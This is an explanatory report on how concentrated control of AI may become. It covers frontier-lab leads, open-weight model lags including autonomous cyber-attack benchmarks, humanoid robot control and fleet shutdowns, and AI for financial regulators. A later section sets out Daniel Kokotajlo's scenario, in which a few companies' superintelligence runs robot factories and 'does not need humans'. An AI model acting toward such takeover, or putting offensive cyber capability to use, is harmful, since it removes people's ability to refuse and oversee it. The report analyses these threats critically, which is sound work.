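High costs explain why few are ahead at any one time. Some also argue that the leaders could pull further ahead once AI does much of the work of AI research. A lab would have its best model propose ideas, write the code for experiments and analyse the results. This would speed up the lab's research, so its next model would come sooner and be a better researcher than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1965, in which machines that design better machines cause an "intelligence explosion".

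A follower could fall much further behind if AI researchers speed up the leader's work. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and both are advancing at the same speed when AI researchers double the leader's speed. A year later, the leader has made two more years' worth of ordinary progress and the follower has made one. The follower is now where the leader was seven and a half months earlier. Measured in ordinary progress, the gap has grown from three months to fifteen.

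Now suppose the follower's speed also doubles once it reaches the level of ability at which the leader's doubled. It gets there after three months and stays three months behind from then on. Those three months contain twice as much progress as before, so the gap in ability has still doubled. The blogger thezvi made a similar point in *On Kimi K3*, writing that this Chinese open-weight model was fewer months behind than its predecessors had been, "but the months are denser now".

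Whether the lead keeps growing therefore depends on whether followers get both an AI that does AI research equally well and enough chips to run it. A lab could delay their access to such an AI by keeping its best model to itself.

Waiting for experiments to run might slow every developer, including the leader. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for chips to finish. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the speed. The even split is invented, but the large share of compute that OpenAI used for experiments suggests that the limit matters. AI might reduce the wait by choosing better experiments or finding ways to train models with fewer operations.

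Money and chip production also limit how fast the top labs can grow. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the top labs have taken up most of the spare chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth in compute would then require spending to more than double every year, which the world could afford only if the whole economy grew dramatically faster. A chip shortage would not necessarily help followers catch up, because they need chips too.

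### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models currently catch up with closed ones quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag as the number of days between an open model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November.

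The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models were between two and six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1, which made headlines in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Barry measured the lag the same way as Raschka but on a different scale, an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The index estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so it can compare models tested on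 different benchmarks. Barry's result predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may explain part of the disagreement with Raschka.

Other tests of hacking ability gave similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks, including one where a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete a 32-step attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the tasks, and got about as far in the 32-step attack as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could, five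 months after Anthropic announced that model and let only selected defenders use it.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag in general ability of four months since January 2026, slightly up from the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. The lag in AISI's hacking tests narrowed, but neither change is large enough to show a lasting trend.

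All these estimates may understate the lag, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with secret questions, and four to six months on nine public ones. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, rated GLM-5.2 equal overall to a model OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A lag of three months is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, and even ten months is a short time to make use of a monopoly.

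### How followers keep up

One way to catch up is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It thus benefits from research it did not have to do. American labs often accuse Chinese companies of this.

Distillation does not seem to be the whole explanation. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has about 300 employees and far less compute than the American labs. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The analyst Dylan Patel credited a small, talented team with strong research and good data, and noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. thezvi thought answers from Claude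 had clearly helped, but noted that Kimi K3 was also the largest open model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights.

Followers can also buy the practice environments that leaders have already paid to develop for training models. One such environment might be a piece of software with a fault to repair and a program that checks the repair. The newsletter Interconnects describes how leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, which followers, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. Like distillation, this lowers the cost of following the leaders much more than the cost of overtaking them.

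Some also hope that many small owners could pool their chips. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small adjustment to the weights, so developers put them close together and connect them with fast links. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In a test with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication.

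In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 on machines spread over three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the run needed about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The example run at the start of this section needs about 17,000 times as many.

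A single company can also spread a training run over many sites. Google trained the first version of its Gemini model across several of its own data centres. Big companies have a strong reason to do this, because electricity is scarce and splitting a run means they don't need to find all the power in one place. Akimitsu notes that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. The technique could therefore help the largest developers as much as their challengers.

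### What a downloaded model does not provide

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few can run it. The file is about 1.56 terabytes. Running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, and the browser maker Mozilla lists 64 or more chips for serving it to users, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, which advocates open models, describes this one as open but says most people who have it can't run it. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a common index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

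This is a modest obstacle for a single user, because hosting companies rent out access to open models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a comparable closed model. Models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card also match the frontier within a year, according to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The shortage of chips matters much more to someone who wants to run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 equalled about 27,000 groups of 64 H100s. A ministry or university with one such group might run an equally clever model, but it could not put thousands of copies to work on a problem. In the view of Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, Moonshot showed that a small lab can build a frontier model even if it cannot afford to serve one.

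The published lags also leave out models that labs have not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of three months is really six. Outsiders also cannot distil a model until they can query it. Unreleased models are the strongest argument against the claim that open models will always keep up, especially if labs use them to speed up their own research.

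Open models also come from few developers. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models, of which only 23 were better than every open model before them. The recent leaders came mainly from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, all Chinese. Amazon, which makes the best American open model, is also one of the five big owners of chips. Interconnects finds that the market for open models is much more crowded than the market for closed ones, which has four substantial providers, but that use is heavily concentrated in a few open models.

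These developers could stop publishing their models' weights. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese government allows the release of such powerful models. He suspected that Chinese companies give their weights away partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. If he is right, they could stop releasing open models as they get more chips. They also have a financial reason to stop. Closed providers received 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter in mid-2025, although Chinese open models accounted for about two thirds of the platform's use a year later.

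Even if developers stop publishing their models, anyone with the chips can keep using those already published, and the developers cannot monitor that use or enforce rules for it.

### Many agents instead of one system

So far both sides have assumed that the most powerful AI is a single model, and have disagreed about how many organisations will have one. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability could instead first appear in a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, none of which has that ability by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI".

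An agent asked for an investment report, for example, might split up the job and hire other agents. One could find company filings, another could extract the figures, and a third could write and run the calculations. A different firm may have built each agent. Like a company, the group can do things that no member can do alone. It may also be cheaper, because small specialised models can handle all but the hardest steps, which need a frontier model.

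Such a group of agents could arise without anyone deciding to build it, like the order Hayek saw in markets, and it might have no single owner who could stop it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety rules for dealings between agents as well as for each agent. They propose controlled virtual economies, partly or fully sealed off from the outside, with rules for transactions, auditable records, and reputations that agents can lose.

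This picture of many agents is a serious alternative to the super-brain, but it describes a possibility without showing how close it is. It is also less distinct from concentrated ownership than it seems. Thousands of agents with different names and employers may send their questions to the same three or four models, and would then tend to make the same mistakes. Whoever runs the marketplace where the agents meet can see who deals with whom and decide who may take part. The agents also need chips, most of which belong to five companies. Any one of these companies could shut down a large share of the agents by closing its customers' accounts.

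## Humanoid robots: where the controlling model runs and who owns it

Some humanoid robots run on their own computers, while others need a data centre to interpret what they see. A robot that carries its own model can keep working if a cloud company closes its owner's account. But the maker can keep a good deal of control over either kind of robot after the sale.

### A slow model and a fast one

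The leading humanoids use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movements. A model large enough to interpret "put the bowls away" runs too slowly to keep a hand steady. Engineers therefore use a large, slow model to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast one to move the joints.

*Helix*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes two models that run wholly on the robot. The slow model, with 7 billion weights, updates its interpretation of the situation seven to nine times a second and outputs a list of numbers that encodes what the robot should be trying to do. The fast model, with 80 million weights, combines the latest list with new camera images and sets targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

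Each model has its own low-power chip, and the fast one never waits for the slow one. If someone moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it, the fast model can redirect the arm immediately, because the goal of picking up the cup has not changed. Figure trained the two models together with the expected lag included, so the fast model learned to work with a slightly old goal.

Google DeepMind put the large model in a data centre instead. In the system *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes, a small decoder on the robot's own computer turns the large model's output into movements. Engineers cut the large model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, but the full system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a movement command. The robot still makes 50 movements a second because each response contains a series of them.

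The advantage of running a model in a data centre is that it does not have to fit inside a robot or run off its battery. Google DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics with two smaller systems that ran on a workstation with a single graphics card. Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the 20 tasks, and it was the only one that ever managed some of the hardest, such as wrapping a wire around a pair of headphones. All three systems learned from the same mix of data, but they also differed in design, so the test doesn't show how much of Gemini Robotics' better performance came from its size.

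### What has to be on board

Suppose a robot's joints need a correction every 5 milliseconds, and a message's round trip to the data centre takes 100 milliseconds. The data centre could send a correction every 5 milliseconds, because many messages can be in transit at once, but each would rely on sensor readings at least 100 milliseconds old by the time it arrived. If the data centre instead sent the 20 corrections needed per round trip in one batch, the last would rely on readings almost 200 milliseconds old by the time it was used.

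Whether that is too old depends on the job. A glass that slips from a robot's fingers falls about 0.1 millimetres in 5 milliseconds and 5 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so the robot has to control its grip on board. Balance is more forgiving. Treat the robot as a stiff pole with its weight at height h above the ankles. If it starts to topple from a small lean θ<sub>0</sub>, the lean after t seconds is

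θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> cosh(t√(g/h)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at one metre, a lean of 1 degree grows to only 1.05 degrees in 100 milliseconds, but to about 11 degrees in a second. A robot might therefore balance despite the ordinary delay and still fall over when the connection drops for a moment. It needs its balance control on board, and also a rule for what to do when commands stop coming, such as standing still.

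*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the work in much the same way. Reasoning about the task and learning can often happen remotely, but the robot itself has to control its movements, check each action and deal with late messages. Cameras, queues at a shared server, the model and the motors all add delay, as does the network.

| Job | How often | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Balance and contact | Every millisecond in Figure's newer design | On the robot |
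| Joint targets | Every 5 milliseconds | On the robot, or remotely in batches if nothing unexpected happens |
| Interpreting the scene | Every 110–140 milliseconds in Helix | Either |
| Choosing the next step of a chore | Every few seconds | Either |
| Training | Before the robot starts work, and again for each update | In a data centre |

Both companies have since extended their designs. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third model, with 10 million weights, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. With it, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help, completing 61 separate actions in four minutes.

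Google DeepMind now offers models that run in the cloud and models that run on the robot. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the Gemini Robotics 2 family of July 2026 has one model for movement, one for planning and a lighter one that needs no network connection. The version that followed in November still runs on cloud servers and has a delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Because of network delay, the fastest layer of control has to run on the robot, but makers can choose where to run the rest.

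### How many there are and what they do

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year. All the makers in the table are Chinese.

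| Maker | Share, first half of 2026 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTECH | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Galbot | 5% | 5.0% |
| Booster Robotics | Outside the top five | 5.3% |
| Leju | 2.9% | Outside the top five |

Other firms' counts differ by several thousand. For the first half, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 robots and IDC nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, and its report is the source for the headline of WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The American makers Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025, out of about 13,000 worldwide, according to People's Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

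For humanoid robot makers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, used above to measure concentration in the AI supply chain, fell from about 2,860 in the first half of the year to about 1,960 in the third quarter, leaving out the small makers. That is equivalent to going from 3.5 equal-sized firms to 5.1. Robot making is still more concentrated than the use of frontier models on OpenRouter, but its concentration is falling quickly. China alone has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

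Counterpoint found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, rather than to what people usually mean by work. Another 19% went to service and guiding, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but its commercial category might include robots hired out to dance at shopping centres. By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months. Factories install more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots a year, about 75 times that rate.

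The best-documented factory job for a humanoid robot is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, the Figure 02 robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. It worked behind extra safety barriers and placed about one part every 50 seconds. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* (2026) reports that BMW announced a second project there in June 2026, in which the newer Figure 03 sorts jumbled parts into the order that assembly workers need.

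At several Mercedes-Benz factories in Europe, Apollo 2 robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car components with a 96% success rate. At BMW's pace, a 4% failure rate would mean a failure about every 20 minutes. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. Service work is further along. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, and Galbot's robots have gone from trials to daily operation in pharmacies.

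A small business can already afford a humanoid robot. The American-Norwegian company 1X prices its NEO home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month. AgiBot's revenue for the first half was close to $300 million on 9,700 robots, which suggests an average price of at most $31,000, or less if much of that revenue came from services. But NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy, and its owner can book a remote human expert to supervise it during unfamiliar chores.

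### Brooks's doubts about hands

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks robots will not learn to use their hands skillfully from videos of people at work, as companies expect them to. In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that videos do not record touch, which a human hand senses with about 17,000 receptors. Speech and image recognition succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare the data, and Brooks saw no comparable tradition for touch. He also considered full-size walking robots dangerous to stand near, because they store a lot of energy to stay upright and release it when they fall. He expected future robots to have wheels and still be called humanoids.

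Makers have developed robots with a sense of touch, though so far they have shown it mostly in demonstrations. Figure's newest robot has fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip, and a camera in each palm for when the hand blocks the view from the head. In Figure's videos, it picks a single pill out of a box and pushes exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe, but the videos don't show how often it fails.

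Their answer on video is better supported. Figure first trained Helix 2.5, which it presented in September 2026, on a collection of human behaviour called Index, and then tested it in 30 homes it had never been in. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold towels with the corners within an inch of each other, or make a bed. It got no credit for a partly finished job, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, while a model with the same design and task training but no Index training succeeded in 9%.

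So video helps a great deal, at least with toys, towels and bedding, which a robot can handle even with a clumsy grip. The 56% success rate for tidying 14 toys is also better than it looks, because small errors add up over a long chore. If each toy is an independent attempt, the robot handles each one correctly about 96% of the time (0.96<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.56).

Google DeepMind's figures for finer work are closer to what Brooks would expect. With Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to close a zip-lock bag. Version 2.5 raised success rates in the laboratory by 30–100% over the previous version, but even a doubling would leave screwing in a bulb at 72%. Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the last 4% at Mercedes-Benz would be difficult too. Brooks seems to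 have underestimated what robots can learn from video, but he may still be right about hands. Some makers have also moved towards wheels, as he expected. Galbot, for example, launched a wheeled, two-armed robot for heavy loads in January 2026.

### Who can change a robot or stop it

A household that owns a robot may not control the model that runs it. If the model runs in a data centre, the company that operates it can cut off access, leaving the robot able to balance and react but not to interpret instructions. If the model runs on board, the robot keeps working, but the maker may still be the only one who can inspect or replace the weights. If the owner refuses an update, the robot stays as it is while other people's robots improve.

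One model can also drive many robots at once. Figure ran the same weights on two robots that put away groceries together, without training either for its role. Google DeepMind offers its models for use in other companies' robots. It announced Gemini Robotics 2 with the words "One brain. For any robot" (ETV Bharat, *Gemini Robotics 2*, 2026). Its partners include Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Someone who buys a robot from such a partner depends on both the manufacturer and the less visible company that supplies the model.

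Data may strengthen the position of whoever supplies the model. Luo Jianlan, AgiBot's chief scientist, has said that more robots at work gather more real-world data, which allows better models. Figure also collects data without robots. According to Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, more than 86,000 people a week film their daily activities for the company with phones and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of footage every second. At that rate, Figure gathers 500 hours of video in about 14 minutes. It used the same amount of remotely operated robot movement to train the first Helix. Video records movement less well than data from a robot, but a university laboratory could not collect video on that scale.

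Some developments point away from central control. Figure built the slow model in the first Helix on an open-weight model that anyone could have used. Unitree sells mainly to researchers, teachers and software developers, and Booster Robotics attracts similar customers with low prices and robots they can program themselves. These buyers can write or choose their own control software, so a maker would find it much harder to direct their robots as a fleet.

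### Waymo's pause

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is an example of central control of a working fleet. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a closed stretch of freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated intrusions into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) notes that an earlier restriction and corrections after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem.

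Despite that headline, California could order a pause only within the state, and Waymo itself extended it to the rest of the country. Its driverless cars had been using freeways in five areas, three of them outside California, in Arizona, Texas and Florida, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The cars kept working on city streets, and Waymo continued freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel.

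Waymo was able to restrict its whole fleet even though the model that drives each car runs on a computer in the car, not in a data centre. Waymo owns its cars, whereas a company that sells robots to households no longer owns them. But if that company controls the software, it could restrict the robots it has sold in a similar way, and a contract might allow it to.

A central halt is useful for safety. Waymo says its taxis crash far less than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). But cars that share software can also share a fault, and three of Waymo's entered the same closure. One decision dealt with all of them. If a regulator found a fault in thousands of independently programmed robots, it would have to reach each owner. However, a company could also use a central halt to withdraw robots from a customer, city or country that had come to rely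 on them. Waymo's case is reassuring mainly because an outside authority could see the problem on a public road and had the legal power to act, whereas a robot in a private home or factory is harder to watch.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Brooks is also known for an older argument that would make robots far more important. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that an intelligent system has to connect its ideas to the physical world through its own sensors and movements. Applied to the forecast, the argument has three premises: general intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world; a system gets that understanding only by acting and observing the results; and text, pictures and simulations cannot replace that experience. If all three hold, AI in a data centre will eventually stop improving, and the most capable AI will have a body.

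Models without bodies have made the conclusion hard to defend in its general form. They write software, and as the hacking tests showed, some can build complete attacks on computer systems on their own. In tests, the research group METR found that models could reliably finish coding tasks that take people about an hour, and that this length was doubling every six months, as Luisa Rodriguez discussed in a September 2025 interview. Current models manage much longer tasks. Defenders of the argument can reply that these models learned from people who have bodies, which is true but gives up the premise that a system needs experience of its own.

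The case is better for physical skill. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model not trained on robot movements, on a simulated two-armed robot. It wrote code to move the arms and succeeded in 27% of attempts, while a version with extra training in spatial reasoning succeeded in 53%. On a real robot, that version never managed to fold a dress. Given ten demonstrations of each task, it folded the dress in 56% of attempts, and its average success rate over three real tasks rose from 25% to 65%.

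Figure's change of method also gives the argument some support. Helix 02 started from a model that had already learned from images and text, whereas Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights on human behaviour. That might mean that knowledge from the internet is of limited use for moving around a home, although Figure's published comparison does not test this directly. But the bodies in Index are human, and Figure trained its balance model entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Even if robots' own experience proves essential for dexterity, a company could pool it in a data centre, train one model on it and send that model to every robot, which would make the central system stronger.

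### Machines that build

Robots are also worth watching because a model in a data centre cannot do physical work. Whoever commands it has to persuade or pay people to mine, build and carry, and people can refuse, as Chile's truckers did in 1972. Robots that do this work would remove that check on power, and robots that can fight would remove a more important one, which is that soldiers can refuse to fight.

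Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described to Rodriguez how this might happen. He starts from *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at almost everything, which a few companies run in data centres. At first the AI directs unskilled workers through their phones, using the camera to see what they are doing and telling them which part goes where. Meanwhile, its owners buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, since cars and robots use similar parts. The AI then steers the robots' arms from the data centre as they weld and assemble. Those robots build more factories, which make more robots. Most need not be humanoid, and Kokotajlo lists mining machines, construction robots and driverless vehicles.

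Kokotajlo thinks such an economy could in principle double every few weeks, because grass does so with sun and a little water. Going from 50,000 robots to 50 million takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year and less than five months at one every two weeks. Current forecasts imply much slower growth than that. IDC (2026) and Smart Analytics Global both expect around half a million humanoids to ship in 2030, about eight times Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2026.

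Those forecasts assume that people keep designing and building the robots, whereas Kokotajlo's scenario begins when people stop. The grass comparison shows only that rapid doubling is physically possible. Unlike grass, robots need chips, copper and precision gears, each of which has its own supply chain. The long wait for grid connections would also delay new factories unless they generated their own power. Kokotajlo accepts that making enough robots would be more of a bottleneck than learning to control them. That seems right, since the split between slow and fast models already lets a data centre direct a robot without handling every joint correction.

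If the scenario came about, humanoids would be tools of the central system. Kokotajlo expects one to five companies, each running many copies of a few models, to decide almost everything, and says that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". But American companies currently own most of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids. An American lab that wanted millions of robots soon would have to buy them from China or build an industry that China already has, and a Chinese maker would need enough compute to run the AI that controls its robots.

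## Market stabilisation: AI for financial regulators and central banks

Steadying markets is one of the jobs people most often imagine for a super-brain. Regulators already limit how much banks may borrow, and central banks already lend to banks that run short of cash or buy assets that nobody else wants. Economists call such measures *macroprudential regulation* when they are meant to protect the whole financial system rather than single firms.

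Much of market stabilisation is meant to prevent *fire sales*. Suppose several funds own the same bond and their clients all want their money back. The funds have to sell quickly, so the price falls, and the lower price forces other owners to sell too. A central bank that knew in advance which funds would sell which bonds could intervene where it was needed.

### A model that learns from who owns what

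In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) built a model to forecast such trades. Their data show how much of each share, bond or other asset each institution held in every quarter since the start of 2005. The data form a network that links investors to the assets they held. A *graph transformer* is a neural network designed for such data.

The model first describes every investor and every asset by 256 numbers, which it computes from basic facts such as the type of fund or the currency of a bond. It then updates these numbers in three rounds. In each round, an asset collects information from its owners, and an investor collects information from the assets it owns:

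information collected = sum over all links of (size of holding × attention × message).

The message is a processed version of the numbers at the other end of the link. The model calculates a weight for each link, called attention, and learns during training which links matter most.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each message is a single number for how likely a fund is to face withdrawals. Fund A has 0.9, fund B has 0.1, and both links get an attention of 0.5. If A holds three units of a bond and B holds one, the bond's total is 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.4. If B held three units and A held one, the total would be 0.6. In the next round, the bond passes this information to fund C, which also owns it. Even if C has no dealings with A, a forced sale by A would lower the value of C's holding.

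Clayton and Coppola trained the model to fill in holdings they had hidden and to forecast each investor's trades over the following quarter. They did not train it directly on fire sales, because a model trained that way might fit past cases closely but fail on new ones. The model uses the same weights for every investor and asset, so it can also make forecasts for a fund that was not in its training data.

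This system is small, with about 3.6 million weights. Clayton and Coppola trained it on four H100 chips, whereas the frontier training run in the earlier example needs about 290,000. They used data from a commercial supplier, FactSet. A university or a hedge fund could therefore build something similar, and a central bank's main advantage would be its confidential data.

### How accurate the forecasts are

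The model filled in the hidden holdings very well, with a correlation above 0.90 between its answers and the true values. Trades were much harder to forecast, with a correlation just under 0.30, so the forecasts accounted for about 9% of the variation in trades. The model did almost as well on quarters left out of its training as on those it had trained on. It also did about as well for actively managed funds as for all investors, so its success does not come just from funds that mechanically follow an index.

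The market crash of 2020 was a stricter test, because Clayton and Coppola trained the model only on data from before the pandemic, up to September 2019. *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) reports that the model, trained on 14 years of data, accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash.

That headline overstates what the test can show. Before training, Clayton and Coppola subtracted the average change in investors' holdings of each asset. The model therefore forecasts which investors will sell more of a bond than its other owners do, not whether everyone will sell, so it could not have warned anyone in 2019 that a crash was coming. It also uses quarterly data, while share prices in 2020 fell from their peak to their lowest point in about five weeks.

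*The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (Clayton and Coppola, 2026) compares the model with older methods, which the 2025 paper did not do. It studies investors other than banks, who together hold nearly $40 trillion. Much of the risk in the financial system moved to these investors when bank regulation became stricter after 2008. The newer model forecasts their trades substantially better than existing approaches, including in crises. It also has more than ten times the explanatory power of traditional approaches for why some assets lose more than others in times of stress. That is a large improvement, but the model may still explain only a small share of these differences, since a rise from 1% to 10% would also be tenfold.

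Even a perfect map of weak points would not show what might set off the selling. For that, researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) have proposed a separate indicator, SPOT, which uses AI to analyse millions of financial news reports and estimate how likely and how severe possible trigger events are (Cyprus Mail, *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring*, 2026).

### Investors who expect a rescue

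A good forecast can go wrong once a regulator acts on it, because a pattern in old data may disappear when people adapt to a new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

Suppose a fund can spend $100 on a safe bond that pays $104 after a year, or on a risky one that pays $108 in a normal year. In one year out of ten there is a crisis, and the fund has to sell the risky bond for $60. On average, the risky bond brings in

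0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 60 = $103.20,

so a fund that wants the highest average return buys the safe one.

Now suppose the central bank gets a model that spots fire sales early, and starts buying the risky bond in a crisis so that its price never falls below $85. The average becomes 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 85 = $105.70, and the fund switches to the risky bond. The fund would switch at any expected rescue price above $68.

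As other funds do the same, holdings of the risky bond grow from $10 billion to $50 billion. The model's data include the new holdings, but its estimates of how owners behave come from the years before the rescues. If cautious owners used to sell a tenth of their holdings in a crisis, it forecasts sales of $5 billion. But the typical owner may now be a fund that borrowed heavily to buy the bond and has to sell half. The central bank would then face $25 billion of sales after preparing for $5 billion. The model might miss this change because Clayton and Coppola do not list investors' debts among its inputs.

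Investors might also do the opposite and avoid whatever the model monitors. Coppola told Gilson that investors may take their risks where regulators see less.

### When prediction is enough

Clayton and Coppola do not think the Lucas critique makes such models useless. In their theory, investors first choose what to buy, then some have to sell early, and finally the remaining assets pay off. The regulator can tax early sales to reduce them and so support the price. The benefit of the tax depends on how strongly it affects the price and on how much investors are about to sell. A regulator using a model that only predicts can estimate the sales but not the tax's effect on the price.

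A simplified version with one asset shows why that can still be valuable. Let L be the coming sales, b the effect of the tax on the price, t the size of the tax and c a measure of the harm it does by distorting people's decisions. The regulator's gain is

b × L × t − c × t²/2,

which is largest when t = bL/c. Suppose b and c are both 1, and sales will be either 0 or 10 with equal probability. Without a forecast, the regulator sets the tax for average sales of 5 and gains 12.5 on average. With a perfect forecast, it sets no tax in the first case and a tax of 10 in the second, and gains 25 on average.

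The forecast is thus worth 12.5. If the tax had no effect on the price, the forecast would be worth nothing, and if the effect were twice as strong, it would be worth 50. Clayton and Coppola find more generally that prediction and knowledge of cause and effect make each other more valuable. A regulator should therefore put the most effort into forecasting sales in the markets where it already knows that its interventions work. That knowledge has to come from sources other than the forecast, such as economic theory or past interventions.

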